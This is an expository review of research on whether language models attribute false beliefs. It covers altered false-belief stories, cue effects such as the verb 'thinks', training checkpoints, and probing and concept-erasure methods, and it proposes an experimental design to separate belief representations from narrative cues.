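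Researchers have recently compared belief sensitivity across models and over the course of training. Larger models trained on more text do better with beliefs, and in the model studied most closely, answers about where objects were located improved before answers about beliefs. But much of the apparent sensitivity to belief depends on whether the final sentence contains the word "thinks", and the order in which the abilities appear is consistent with both belief-specific representations and narrative proxies.

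### Altered false-belief stories

In early 2023, Michal Kosinski claimed that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 could solve false-belief tasks about as well as nine-year-olds. In response, Ullman's *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023) changed the stories so that the false belief disappeared. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that she would believe the label, but it still gave "chocolate" a 95% probability when the bag was transparent and 98% when Sam couldn't read. Kosinski later used forty new tasks, and GPT-4 did about as well on them as six-year-olds, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). Natalie Shapira and colleagues tested Ullman's alterations more systematically and found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were right only 18.8% of the time when the container was transparent.

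Newer models handle most of these alterations. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini, all of which reason at length before answering. The items were newly written so that models could not have seen them in training. The models usually passed items with transparent bags, unreadable labels and trustworthy friends. However, none fully passed when somebody moved an object between two transparent containers, and all failed when the object was *on* the containers instead of in them. In one such story, Claude called the problem a classic false-belief task and concluded that a man returning from school would look for his flower where he had left it, although it was now in plain view. The study had only two items for each alteration.

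These failures may come more from misunderstanding the situation than from misunderstanding the character's mind. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024) added one missing inference at a time to stories like that of Anna, who finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam". GPT-4 was right about 20% of the time without any addition, 40% when told that Anna looks at the container, and 90% when also told that she recognises what is inside. When told instead that she recognises what the label says, it was right only 27% of the time, so the extra sentence alone doesn't explain the gain. GPT-4 apparently failed to infer that someone who looks at ice cream through clear plastic will know what it is. But telling the model that Anna recognises the contents nearly tells it what she believes, so the 90% doesn't show that GPT-4 can work out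 beliefs from the facts.

### Forty-one models and the same 192 passages

Ullman and Pi's team each studied one or two OpenAI models, and the company discloses little about how it trained them. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 open-weight models from five families. They reused the 192 passages from the GPT-3 study in the first section, which consist of 12 storylines with 16 versions each. The versions of Sean's story, for example, differ in four ways: whether he sees Anna move the book, whether the final sentence says where he "thinks" it is or where he "goes to get" it, which location the story mentions first, and which it mentions last.

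For each passage, the researchers calculated how strongly the model favoured the original location:

log-odds = log p("box") − log p("basket")

A positive value is right if Sean was away, and a negative one is right if he saw the move. To find out whether his presence made a difference, they fitted two regressions to each model's 192 values. One used all four factors and allowed the effect of Sean's presence to vary between storylines. The other left out the overall effect of his presence. A likelihood-ratio test then measured how much worse the second regression fitted:

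LR = 2 × (log-likelihood of the full regression − log-likelihood of the reduced one)

The researchers ran this test 41 times, so they used the Holm–Bonferroni correction. The smallest p-value must be below 0.05/41, the next below 0.05/40, and so on until one fails. Fourteen of the 41 models (34%) passed, and all 14 shifted in the right direction.

This percentage measures sensitivity, not accuracy. A model whose log-odds averaged 3 when Sean was away and 1 when he was present would be sensitive to his presence, but it would nearly always answer "box" and so have an accuracy of about 50%. The 41 models averaged 56.4% accuracy, and the best reached 74.5%, the same as GPT-3 in the earlier study.

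The 34% also depends on the sample. Many of the 41 models are base and instruction-trained versions of the same model, and some are very small. A supplementary test found that all seven larger models it covered, including versions of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, were sensitive. Their likelihood ratios were all above 6, but a ratio near 6 would have been too small to count as sensitive among the original 41.

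Model size was the only property that clearly predicted accuracy. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with an increase of about 8 percentage points in accuracy. Neither the amount of training text nor instruction training had a clear independent effect. Jamali and colleagues' responsive units were also more common in larger models. However, the most accurate model was OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, which outperformed the 32-billion-parameter version.

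### Why the models don't account for the human results

Trott and colleagues also tested whether the models' probabilities could explain people's answers. For every model, knowing whether Sean saw the move improved predictions of people's answers by a large margin, even after accounting for the model's log-odds for the passage. It should not have helped if people relied only on the kind of word statistics a language model learns. The effect of Sean's presence was also larger in people than in any of the 41 models.

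This test is demanding because a model's log-odds are an imperfect measure of the statistics a person might have learned. Sean's presence could therefore improve the prediction even if people used only those statistics. The result shows that these models don't reproduce human sensitivity, but it doesn't show that people need a separate ability to represent minds.

The human benchmark depends on who counts as having understood the story. In the original experiment, Trott and colleagues excluded 513 of 1,156 participants for incorrectly answering where the object was at the beginning or end. The remaining participants scored 82.7%. When the researchers kept the excluded participants and dropped only answers that named neither location, human accuracy was 73.1%, slightly below the best models.

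Excluding inattentive people is reasonable, but nobody applied the same filter to the 41 models, so their scores include passages they may have misunderstood. Scoring each model only on passages where it also gets the facts right would make the comparison fairer and help distinguish difficulty tracking beliefs from difficulty understanding the story.

### The effect of "thinks"

GPT-3 leaned towards the book's original location when the sentence said what Sean "thinks". Most of the 41 models did the same, and the effect was stronger in larger ones. People did too, with an effect near the middle of the models' range. Word statistics may therefore be enough to explain this part of human behaviour.

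This is probably because speakers tend to say "Sean knows" when they agree with him, while "Sean thinks the book is in the box" suggests that it may be somewhere else. A model that has learned this will favour the original location after "thinks", which is right if Sean was away but wrong if he watched Anna move the book.

Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, found this pattern in 17 models on the same passages. The table shows how often each size of OLMo 2 chose the original location at the end of its main pretraining, calculated from the accuracies they reported. A perfect model would choose that location 100% of the time when Sean was away and 0% of the time when he saw the move.

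| Size | "Thinks", Sean away | "Thinks", Sean saw | "Goes to get", Sean away | "Goes to get", Sean saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 29% | 25% | 25% | 23% |
| 7B | 56% | 31% | 4% | 0% |
| 13B | 94% | 81% | 54% | 10% |
| 32B | 98% | 65% | 83% | 25% |

In stories with "thinks", the 13B model answered nearly all the false-belief versions correctly, but it gave the same answer in 81% of the versions where Sean knew the truth. Its false-belief score alone therefore overstates how well it did the task. The model distinguished the two situations better without the verb, when its answers differed by 44 percentage points instead of 13.

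The d′ measure used earlier for steering separates preference from sensitivity. For the 32B model, d′ is about 1.7 with "thinks" and 1.6 without it, so the verb seems to change which location this model prefers but not how well it distinguishes the two situations. For the 13B model, d′ is about 0.7 with the verb and 1.4 without it. These values are rough because they come from only 48 passages of each kind.

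Ullman's results contain a hint of the same effect. In one of his stories, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is away. GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that Mark "thinks" the cat is in the basket, though he had moved it himself, but only 54% that he "will look for" it there. (The story says that both men "don't know what happened in the room when they were away", which may also have misled the model.)

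Reasoning before answering doesn't necessarily remove the preference for old locations. De Haan and colleagues reproduce another team's results for a reworded version of ToMi. In those results, OpenAI's o3-mini, when given the most time to reason, answered 99.5% of false-belief questions correctly but only 28.5% of true-belief ones.

The verb matters when interpreting evidence from model internals because a direction for "thinks" can be mistaken for a direction for false belief. Kouwenhoven and colleagues made a vector by subtracting OLMo 2 7B Instruct's activations for passages with "goes to get" from those for matching passages with "thinks". The two passages in each pair describe the same events, so the vector contains nothing about whether Sean was away. Adding it at layers 10 to 12 raised accuracy on false-belief passages without "thinks" and lowered it on true-belief passages. The researchers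 computed the vector for each storyline from the other 11, so it could not simply carry details of the story being tested.

A steering vector can thus improve false-belief answers without carrying any information about what the character knows. This could explain part of the improvement that Zhu and colleagues reported, since their best direction also lowered true-belief accuracy. It does not explain the largest gains that Bortoletto and colleagues reported, because accuracy rose on both true-belief and false-belief stories.

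### Story facts and beliefs during training

In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) tested checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training, to see which abilities develop first. They used three sizes of OLMo 2, up to 13 billion parameters, and four of Pythia, up to 12 billion. The OLMo 2 models were trained on between 3.9 and 5 trillion tokens by the end of the first training stage, and the Pythia models on 299 billion.

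The researchers measured belief attribution, which they call mentalizing, with the original 192 passages. To measure situation modelling, they replaced the final sentence of each passage with one of four others, giving 768 new items. For Sean's story, these would be:

- "At the start of the story, Sean put the book in the" (box).
- "At the end of the story, the book was in the" (basket).
- "The person who put the book in the box was" (Sean).
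- "The person who moved the book to the basket was" (Anna).

None of these requires the model to attribute a belief. As before, an item counted as correct if the model gave the right word a higher probability than the alternative.

Neither size nor training alone was enough to improve performance on the belief passages. Pythia stayed around chance at every size, as did the smallest OLMo 2. Only the 7B and 13B versions of OLMo 2 improved, and they did so late in training. This broadly agrees with Steele and colleagues' finding that models of around 3 billion parameters could not reliably derive beliefs, while some with 7 billion could.

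Kouwenhoven and colleagues found an even larger gap between belief attribution and grammar. OLMo 2 exceeded 80% on a grammar test after reading 0.05% of its training text, but needed 12.5% to do better than chance on false beliefs. (They describe this as 25 times longer, but the percentages imply 250 times.)

Rivière and colleagues found that the 13B model's answers about the story's facts generally improved earlier than its answers about beliefs and reached higher accuracy. This was clearest for questions about the book's first and last locations. The model also learned to say who had moved the book.

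However, it did badly when asked who first put the book in the box, favouring Anna over Sean throughout training. The researchers tested whether the difference between "put" and "moved" caused this bias by using "put" in both questions, but the bias remained. The model may have been matching words instead of following events. In the passages, Anna moves the book "from the box to the basket", so her sentence mentions the book and both locations and could match a question about either one.

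### What Anna thinks

Anna moves the book herself, so she always knows where it is. When Rivière and colleagues replaced Sean's name with hers in the final sentence, the answer should therefore have been "basket" in every passage.

The 13B model often mistakenly preferred "box". In the researchers' regression, the word "thinks" multiplied the odds of this mistake by about nine. The odds were also about two and a half times higher when Sean had been away, though his absence has no bearing on what Anna knows. The model could answer that Anna had moved the book to the basket and still favour "box" when asked where she thought it was.

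This is a problem for the idea that the model keeps a separate record of each character's belief. It fits better with a narrative proxy, a signal that somebody in the story has missed something, which affects belief answers about any character. But the model could still keep separate records and sometimes retrieve the wrong one, much as it confuses Sean and Anna when asked who put the book in the box. The direction for "thinks" could make either kind of mistake more common.

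Rivière and colleagues discuss these results in terms of construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. They find the order of development encouraging, since a model should need to know where things are before it can work out who is wrong about them. But they think the contradictory answers suggest that the false-belief task might measure "a collection of overlapping sensitivities" instead of one ability to reason about minds. That seems a fair reading, though the detailed evidence comes from one model.

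### Why the order does not decide the question

Whether a model learned to represent beliefs or to detect missed events, knowledge of the facts should come first. Working out Sean's belief requires knowing where the book was when he left, and detecting that he missed the move requires representing both the move and his absence.

The belief questions may also be harder. Completing "At the end of the story, the book was in the" requires one fact, while inferring Sean's belief requires combining several. A question such as "When Sean left the room, the book was in the" would be a closer match to the belief question, because it requires tracking the same events in the same order, but not anyone's belief. If accuracy on it rose with accuracy on false beliefs, the late improvement would probably reflect a better grasp of sequences of events.

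A sudden improvement can come from a change in the model's preference for one answer rather than a new ability. Towards the end of the first training stage, the 13B model became much better at false-belief passages without "thinks" and, at the same time, much worse at true-belief passages with "thinks". A stronger preference for the original location would produce both changes. The table above suggests that the model had some real sensitivity by the end of pretraining, and calculating d′ at every checkpoint would show whether that sensitivity also grew suddenly.

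The studies of the 41 models, the 17 models and the checkpoints also use the same 192 passages, so they support one another's measurements but don't test the result on different stories. Sean is wrong in all the passages where he was away and in no others, so comparing more models can't separate the effect of his belief from the effect of his absence.

Testing models on more varied cues could narrow the possible explanations for their answers. The GPT-3 study borrows a proposal from research on animals, which is to test whether very different cues, such as closed eyes, a barrier and a turned head, all lead to the same conclusion that someone can't see. Ullman's variations with clear plastic, unreadable labels and phone calls serve a similar purpose. A model that handled all of them would be unlikely to depend on one cue, but it might still use a separate rule for each, and its answers alone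 wouldn't reveal this.

### Following units and subspaces through training

Checkpoints would be more informative if researchers also examined the activations. At each checkpoint, they could count the units that respond differently to true-belief and false-belief stories. They could swap the labels within pairs to estimate how many units would appear to do so by chance, then compare the original count with the model's accuracy on facts and beliefs.

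If the units appeared when the model learned to report locations and changed little when it later learned to answer belief questions, they would probably track story events. If they appeared at the same time as correct belief answers, they would more plausibly represent beliefs, but the timing alone wouldn't show that the model used them. To test that, researchers would need to remove the units at several checkpoints and see whether belief answers got worse while factual answers stayed the same.

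The late change in the 13B model would be a good place to start. If only the model's preference changed, a probe should detect Sean's absence about equally well before and after the change, but the direction for "thinks" should affect the answer more afterwards. If the model instead began to combine Sean's absence with the book's location, a linear probe for the protagonist label should become more accurate at that point.

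Steele and colleagues found separate routers for belief and reality in the fully trained OLMo-2-7B. Running the same subspace search on earlier checkpoints could show whether the model learns to handle beliefs at the same time as other frames, such as paintings and the past. If control over answers about all three appeared together, that would support a common mechanism. If the belief router appeared much later, the model might have learned something extra for beliefs, though it might also have seen fewer useful examples of them.

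The earliest checkpoint, from before the model has learned much about language, could also serve as the untrained baseline that the learned subspaces still lack.

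## An experiment that would separate the explanations

An experiment to separate a false belief from a missed event needs stories in which one occurs without the other, as well as questions about something that has no mind. Jamali and colleagues' story about Ned and an apple is a good starting point because both versions already include a photograph that shows the apple on the tree.

With a few changes, the story could test four explanations of an internal signal. The signal might represent Ned's belief, a cue in the story, any mismatch with reality, or the value that is true in whichever frame the question is about. The full design is a proposal that no published study appears to have run. The text names any researchers who have already run part of it.

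### Four stories and three questions

An apple hangs on a tree, and Ned looks at it in the morning. Later, a gust of wind blows it to the ground. An automatic camera takes one picture, either before or after the gust. Ned either watches the apple fall or is in the shed, unaware that it has fallen. (The camera is automatic so that the story doesn't need a photographer with beliefs of her own.) Each story ends with one of three unfinished sentences, which gives 12 cells:

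| Ned | Picture | "Ned thinks the apple is on the" | "In the picture, the apple is on the" | "The apple is now on the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sees the fall | after | ground | ground | ground |
| sees the fall | before | ground | tree | ground |
| misses the fall | after | tree | ground | ground |
| misses the fall | before | tree | tree | ground |

Ned's belief matches the picture in two of the stories but not in the other two, so a model can't answer questions about the picture by working out what Ned thinks.

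But in all four stories, Ned is wrong exactly when he thinks the apple is on the tree. A signal for "tree" would therefore look like a signal for a false belief. To prevent this, each scenario needs a mirror image. In the mirror image of this one, the wind lifts a kite from the ground into the tree, and Ned is wrong if he thinks it is still on the ground. Let b be +1 if Ned thinks "tree" and −1 if he thinks "ground", let w describe the real location in the same way, and let f be +1 if he is wrong and −1 if he is right. Then

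f = −b × w

In the apple stories w is always −1, so f equals b, while in the kite stories w is always +1, so f equals −b. Across both sets, b and f are uncorrelated, so a probe for one no longer automatically predicts the other.

### Breaking the link between missing an event and being wrong

Ned is still wrong in every story in which he misses the event, and in no others. A model might therefore assume that anyone who misses something will be mistaken. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) cites theory-of-mind researchers with a similar concern, that presuming the protagonist will make a mistake may be enough to pass. Four more conditions separate missing the event from being wrong. In all four, the apple falls before the camera takes its picture.

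| Condition | What happens | Misses the fall | Text contains "unaware" | Ned thinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | Ned sees the fall but is unaware that the gate has blown open | no | yes | ground |
| Told | Ned is unaware of the fall until his sister phones to tell him | yes | yes | ground |
| Misled | Ned sees the fall, but his sister later lies that she has tied the apple back on the tree | no | no | tree |
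| Wrong inference | Ned sees the fall, later finds a ladder by the tree, and concludes that somebody has put the apple back | no | no | tree |

The gate condition keeps the wording of a false-belief story but leaves Ned's belief about the apple true. Ned's sister gives him a message in one condition where his belief is true and in another where it is false, so a signal that only tracks whether somebody told Ned something would not predict whether he is right. In the wrong-inference condition, Ned is mistaken even though he neither missed the fall nor heard anything false.

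These conditions also address a philosophical question. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) distinguish the vehicle of a representation, such as a direction in activation space, from its content, which is what it represents. They ask what makes an internal state represent cats and not just cat-shaped things. Theories of content differ on this, but an experimenter can at least include some cat-shaped things that aren't cats. In this experiment, the equivalent cases are the stories in which Ned is unaware of something but still right.

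### What each explanation predicts

Suppose a researcher finds a signal, such as a unit's value or a probe's score, that is high at the end of the question about Ned when he misses the apple's fall and low when he sees it. In both stories the camera takes its picture after the fall. The explanations agree about these two stories but not about the following items:

| Item | Ned's belief | Story cue | Any mismatch in the story | Value in the frame asked about |
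|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate, ask about Ned | low | high for the word "unaware", low for a missed fall | low | low |
| Told, ask about Ned | low | high | low | low |
| Misled, ask about Ned | high | low | high | high |
| Ned sees the fall, early picture, ask about Ned | low | low | high | low |
| Ned sees the fall, early picture, ask about the picture | low | low | high | high |
| Ned misses the kite's rise, late picture, ask about Ned | low | high | high | low |

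The last item gives a low value for "Ned's belief" because Ned thinks the kite is on the ground, and in the apple stories a low value meant "ground".

For each pair of explanations, these are the items that separate them:

- **Belief and story cue:** told, misled and the kite, plus the gate if the cue is the word "unaware".
- **Belief and mismatch:** both items with the early picture, and the kite.
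- **Belief and frame value:** only the question about the early picture.
- **Story cue and mismatch:** told, misled and both items with the early picture.
- **Story cue and frame value:** told, misled, the question about the early picture, and the kite.
- **Mismatch and frame value:** the question about Ned with the early picture, and the kite.

The design can also detect a signal for "this person is mistaken", which would be specific to minds but would not represent what anyone believes. Such a signal would be high for the misled and kite items and low for the other four, a pattern that matches none of the columns.

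A signal that only selects a frame should be equally strong whether Ned is right or wrong. Jamali and colleagues acknowledge that their method left out units that respond to both kinds of trial, so it could have missed such a signal. An experiment could look for one by comparing questions about Ned with questions about the apple after the same story.

### Predictions for transfer

A probe can combine many units, so it may find a signal that no single unit carries. The researcher would train it on questions about Ned to predict whether he thinks "tree" or "ground", and then apply it unchanged to questions about the picture. If the probe had access to only one noise-free signal, its accuracy on the four apple stories would be:

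| Signal | Questions about Ned | Picture questions, Ned and picture agree | Picture questions, Ned and picture disagree | All picture questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ned's belief, present only when the question is about him | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ned's belief, present for every question | 100% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Missed fall | 100% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Any mismatch in the story | 75% | 100% | 50% | 75% |
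| Value in the frame asked about | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Three of the five signals give 50% accuracy on the picture questions overall. Splitting the results by whether Ned's belief matches the picture shows whether the probe detects nothing relevant or still tracks Ned's belief when the question is about the picture.

In an example with invented numbers, a probe scores 80% on questions about Ned in 40 scenarios that were not in its training data. Each scenario has four picture questions, for a total of 160.

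Suppose the probe scores 50% overall on the picture questions. If it scores 50% both when Ned and the picture agree and when they disagree, it has found no usable signal about the picture. If it scores 80% when they agree and 20% when they disagree, it is still tracking either Ned's belief or his absence, and the told and misled stories would show which.

*Suppose it scores 80% on the picture questions.* If accuracy is about 80% in both halves, the signal follows the frame in the question, so it is not specific to belief, at least at that token and layer. A mismatch signal could reach only 75%, and all its errors would be in the half where Ned and the picture disagree.

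The 160 answers are not independent, because four come from each scenario. If answers within a scenario correlate at 0.3, the standard error around 50% is

√(0.25 / 160) × √(1 + 3 × 0.3) ≈ 5.4 percentage points

An observed 50% would therefore be compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 39% to 61%, so modest transfer could easily go unnoticed with 40 scenarios.

### When transfer misleads

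**Failed transfer can come from a poor probe.** A probe that scores 80% has learned an imprecise direction, which may partly reflect the wording of the belief question. The probe should at least work on a reworded question, such as "Ned will look for the apple on the". If it doesn't, its failure on pictures is only weak evidence that the direction is specific to minds.

The probe's direction can also separate the two kinds of item even when its threshold is in the wrong place. Suppose the words "in the picture" raise every score by the same amount. The probe may then label every item "tree" and get 50% accuracy, even though the true "tree" items still have the higher scores. A constant shift doesn't affect the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen "tree" item scores higher than a randomly chosen "ground" item.

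A second probe, trained on the picture questions themselves, tests whether a linear probe can read the picture's content from the activation at all. If the second probe also scores 50%, the content isn't there in a form that a linear probe can use, and the failed transfer is uninformative. If it scores 80%, the content is there but lies along a different direction, which would be much better evidence for separate representations.

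**A probe can transfer between the two questions just because they share an output format.** At the last token of either question, the model is about to produce "tree" or "ground". A probe may have learned to detect that upcoming word. It would then transfer perfectly from the question about Ned to the one about the picture, but we would learn nothing about how the model worked out either answer.

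One check is to apply the probe to a sentence with no frame, such as one about a bird that has built its nest in the tree. If the probe responds to the coming word "tree" there, it isn't specific to frames. The other is to have the model answer A or B, with the letters assigned to the two places at random. A signal for the next word would then no longer distinguish "tree" from "ground".

### Analysing the activations

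The model has to be able to do the task first. Steele and colleagues, who used stories about a painting of a photograph, required their model to answer at least 80% of each of three kinds of question correctly before they looked at its activations, and it did so only after they revised the prompt. Another useful check is to give the model the questions without the stories. When Jamali and colleagues did this, average accuracy was 47%, so the wording of their questions didn't give the answers away.

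As in the 2023 study, all versions of a scenario, including its mirror image and every extra condition, should be in the same part of the data. Otherwise a probe could learn in training that apples go with "ground". A stricter design would train the probe only on stories in which Ned sees or misses the event, then test it on stories in which he hears about the event or infers it.

For single units, the researcher can swap the labels "sees" and "misses" within matched pairs, as in the benchmark proposed earlier for the 2023 study. But a model with 60 layers of 8,000 units requires 480,000 tests, and dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by that number gives about 0.0000001. With 10,000 random swaps, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0001, so no unit could pass.

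The solution is to record the largest difference anywhere in the model on each swapped run. A unit passes if its real difference exceeds 95% of those maxima, which limits the chance of even one false positive to 5%. The units that pass should then be tested under the other conditions, in scenarios that weren't used to select them.

### Decoding belief with the story cue held fixed

Even with the extra conditions, missed events and false beliefs may still go together in the data as a whole. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, give a way to calculate how far such a link can carry a probe. If β is the difference between how often the cue appears with one label and how often it appears with the other, the cue alone gives an AUROC of

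½ + |β| / 2

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Ned misses the event in 90 of 100 false-belief stories and in 10 of 100 true-belief stories. Then β is 0.8, and a probe that detected only whether Ned missed the event would reach 0.90.

The remedy is to compare only stories with the same value of the cue. Among the 100 stories in which Ned misses the event, one asks whether the 90 false-belief stories score higher than the 10 true-belief ones, and then does the same for the 100 stories in which he sees it. The conditional AUROC is the average of the two results, weighted by the number of pairs in each:

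AUROC_cond = Σ_c v_c × AUROC(belief label | cue = c)

A probe for the missed event falls from 0.90 to 0.50 on this measure. In this example each group has 900 pairs, so only 1,800 of the 10,000 possible pairs between false-belief and true-belief stories count. The told and misled stories should therefore be as common as the standard ones. A set of ordinary false-belief stories with β = 1 would have no pairs to compare.

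An average conditional AUROC of 0.50 could combine a group in which the probe works with one in which its ranking is reversed, so the results for both groups need reporting. As in the first section, the experiment's result holds only for the cues that the researcher listed.

### Concept erasure

Another approach is to remove the story cue from the activations and see whether Ned's belief is still there. He and colleagues describe a widely used method, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which makes the smallest average change to the activations that leaves no linear probe able to predict the chosen label. This is equivalent to giving both groups the same average activation. For an activation h with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the new activation is

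h − Σ^½ P Σ^−½ (h − μ)

Read from right to left, the formula first rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. P then keeps only the part of the activations that lies along the single direction in which the averages for "missed the fall" and "saw the fall" differ. The formula then undoes the rescaling and subtracts that part.

*The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) gives a successful example. It removes information about a document's source or language from numerical summaries of texts, so that texts with similar content end up closer together. The method works better when the unwanted feature lies along a dominant direction of variation, as a text's language probably does. Whether Ned was in the shed is a much subtler feature, so the method may be less effective here.

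Erasure can't separate the explanations on the original stories. If Ned is wrong exactly when he misses the fall, "missed the fall" and "false belief" are the same label, and LEACE removes the same direction for both. A probe for false belief would drop to chance whether it had been detecting the belief or the cue.

A weaker link causes a similar problem. Suppose we want to remove every linear trace of the cue, both overall and among stories with the same belief label. Within each belief group, the average activation must then be the same whether or not Ned missed the event. Call these averages μ_false and μ_true. The remaining overall difference between "missed" and "saw" is

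δ × (μ_false − μ_true)

where δ is how much more often Ned is wrong after missing the event. To make this zero while δ isn't, μ_false and μ_true have to be equal, which removes the linear signal for belief as well. He and colleagues prove this conflict in general. Any global eraser must therefore either destroy the belief signal or leave some of the cue within the belief groups.

They found the second outcome in chest X-rays, where the permitted task was diagnosing a collapsed lung and the information to hide was whether the patient had a chest tube. After LEACE, the X-ray data predicted chest tubes less well than the diagnosis alone did, but among patients with the same diagnosis it still predicted who had a tube. Their alternative, TC-LEACE, removes the unwanted difference only within each group, and it restored most of the diagnostic accuracy lost with LEACE. For Ned, it would remove the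 missed-event signal separately within the true-belief stories and within the false-belief stories. Balancing the stories so that δ is zero prevents the conflict.

Even after balancing, the two signals may lie along similar directions, so removing one can weaken the other. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) calculates this loss for the simplest kind of removal, which is projecting out one direction. If the cosine between the two directions is ρ, the other signal keeps √(1 − ρ²) of its original length, which is 80% when ρ is 0.6 and 31% when ρ is 0.95. A more elaborate linear edit can keep the second signal intact, but it has to amplify other parts of the activation, by a factor of at least 3.2 when ρ is 0.95.

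LEACE also leaves non-linear traces. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an example in which a curved boundary still separates the two groups after erasure. Stronger methods exist, but in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) the label becomes harder to recover as the method keeps fewer dimensions, so more thorough erasure may also remove more of the other information. A linear probe's failure on the data used to fit LEACE is not evidence, because LEACE guarantees it, so the test has to use new scenarios.

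If Ned's belief remained decodable after these steps, it would be hard to attribute the signal to the missed event. If it did not, the result would be ambiguous, because the erasure might have damaged the belief signal too.

### A causal test and a specificity ratio

The researcher would find a direction or subspace using questions about Ned, change it in the same way for all three questions, and compare the effects to find out what the model uses.

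Copying the whole clause "Ned is in the shed" from one story into another would change answers about Ned but not about the picture, because the clause has no bearing on the picture. Every explanation predicts this result, so it would not help separate them. An intervention at the end of the question, on a subspace that could in principle affect any of the answers, would be informative.

The results can be expressed as a specificity ratio, which adapts the transfer index from the router experiments by giving each kind of question its own random level. If e is the percentage of answers that the intervention changes to the other location, and r the percentage that a random intervention of the same size changes, the ratio for pictures is

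R_picture = (e_picture − r_picture) / (e_belief − r_belief)

with a similar ratio for questions about the apple. Steele and colleagues used the same calculation to compare belief with reality. With invented numbers and a random level of 10% for every question, the results might look like this:

| Answers changed about Ned | About the picture | About the apple | R_picture | R_apple | Likely interpretation |
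|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 14% | 12% | 0.05 | 0.03 | specific to beliefs, or to people |
| 90% | 50% | 12% | 0.50 | 0.03 | partly shared with pictures |
| 90% | 82% | 12% | 0.90 | 0.03 | shared by frames other than reality |
| 90% | 82% | 78% | 0.90 | 0.85 | a general value, or the next word |

To separate beliefs from people in the first row, the story could mention the colour of Ned's coat. If the intervention also changed the model's answer about the coat, it would be affecting information about Ned in general, not only his beliefs.

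The ratio is unreliable when the effect on beliefs is small, because the denominator is then close to zero. It can also mislead if the model's answers about pictures are less certain to begin with, since uncertain answers change more easily. Measuring the shift in log-odds as well as the percentage of changed answers would reveal this second problem.

Random interventions may not be a strict enough baseline. When Jamaa and colleagues tested models on mathematics problems, removing the least active units reduced performance significantly more than removing the most active units or random ones. A subspace trained on ordinary questions about the same stories would be a better comparison.

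### Making the model choose between Ned and the picture

The router experiments across frames gave the model only one alternative to reality at a time. A story with three locations could test whether the routers for a belief and a picture separate when the model has to choose between them:

- Ned last sees the apple on the tree.
- A gust blows it onto a bench, where the camera takes its picture.
- A second gust rolls it to the ground.

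The answers for Ned, the picture and the apple are now "tree", "bench" and "ground". One router would learn to change the answer to the picture question from "bench" to "tree", and the other would learn to change the answer about Ned from "tree" to "bench". The anchors would again be about a different object in a different place. Steele and colleagues have already used texts with three values to study beliefs about beliefs in a 14-billion-parameter model, so the format is feasible.

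Finding two separate routers would not be enough to separate the explanations. If the model answers both questions correctly, its activations must differ between them, and a search for a subspace will probably find that difference, which might be only a trace of the word "picture".

Applying the router for Ned, unchanged, to new choices would be more informative. One story could include his sister's belief and an electronic display that should show where the apple is now but has stopped updating. Like a false sign, the display is wrong about the present. If the router selected the sister's belief over the display, it would distinguish minds from objects and not just Ned from a photograph. In another story, Ned could say "bench" while thinking "tree". A router for belief should select "tree", while a router for anything associated with Ned might select either.

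### What researchers have already run

| Part of the design | Closest existing work | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Ned sees or misses the event | Jamali and colleagues, with 38 story pairs | mirror-image scenarios |
| Questions about a picture | the 2021 recordings from human neurons; unit selection by AlKhamissi's and Jamaa's teams, using unrelated stories | belief and picture varied independently in one story, with activations from a language model |
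| Irrelevant event | Bortoletto and colleagues' steering experiments | the same "unaware" wording in both conditions |
| Told | Wu and colleagues' changes to model weights | comparing activations |
| Misled | Saxe and Kanwisher's brain scans | the same comparison in a language model |
| Label swaps and correction for all units | none for these stories | the whole analysis |
| Conditional decoding and erasure | He and colleagues, with images | use on false-belief stories |
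| Specificity ratio | Steele and colleagues, for belief and reality | pictures in the same story |
| Router for belief or picture | none | the whole experiment |

Adding the gate, told and misled stories is the easiest part of the experiment and one of the most useful. Anyone with the original activations could do this without a new method and check whether the same units still respond. The result could rule out the missed-event explanation before anyone trains a router.

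### Which results should hold in other models

A clear result in one model might not hold in the next. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways in which a mechanism in one model can correspond to one in another. For a belief signal in the apple stories, they would be:

- **Functional.** Both models have a signal with the same pattern of high and low values across the conditions.
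- **Positional.** It appears at a similar depth, such as halfway through the layers.
- **Developmental.** It appears after a similar amount of training.
- **Relational.** It has similar connections to other parts, for example by receiving information from the step that works out what Ned saw.
- **Configurational.** It has a similar geometry, such as the same angle between the directions for belief and picture.

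We need only the first to say that two models both represent Ned's belief. We shouldn't expect the same unit number to matter in both, because the numbering of units within a layer is usually arbitrary.

Trott tested two of these correspondences on attention heads that attend to the preceding token. He used nine training runs with different random starting points for each of four small Pythia models, and measured the heads at 16 points in training. The timing of the heads was very consistent, but their positions varied considerably more. Strong attention to the preceding token tended to appear after about 1,000 steps, or 2 billion tokens, and appeared earlier and grew faster in larger models.

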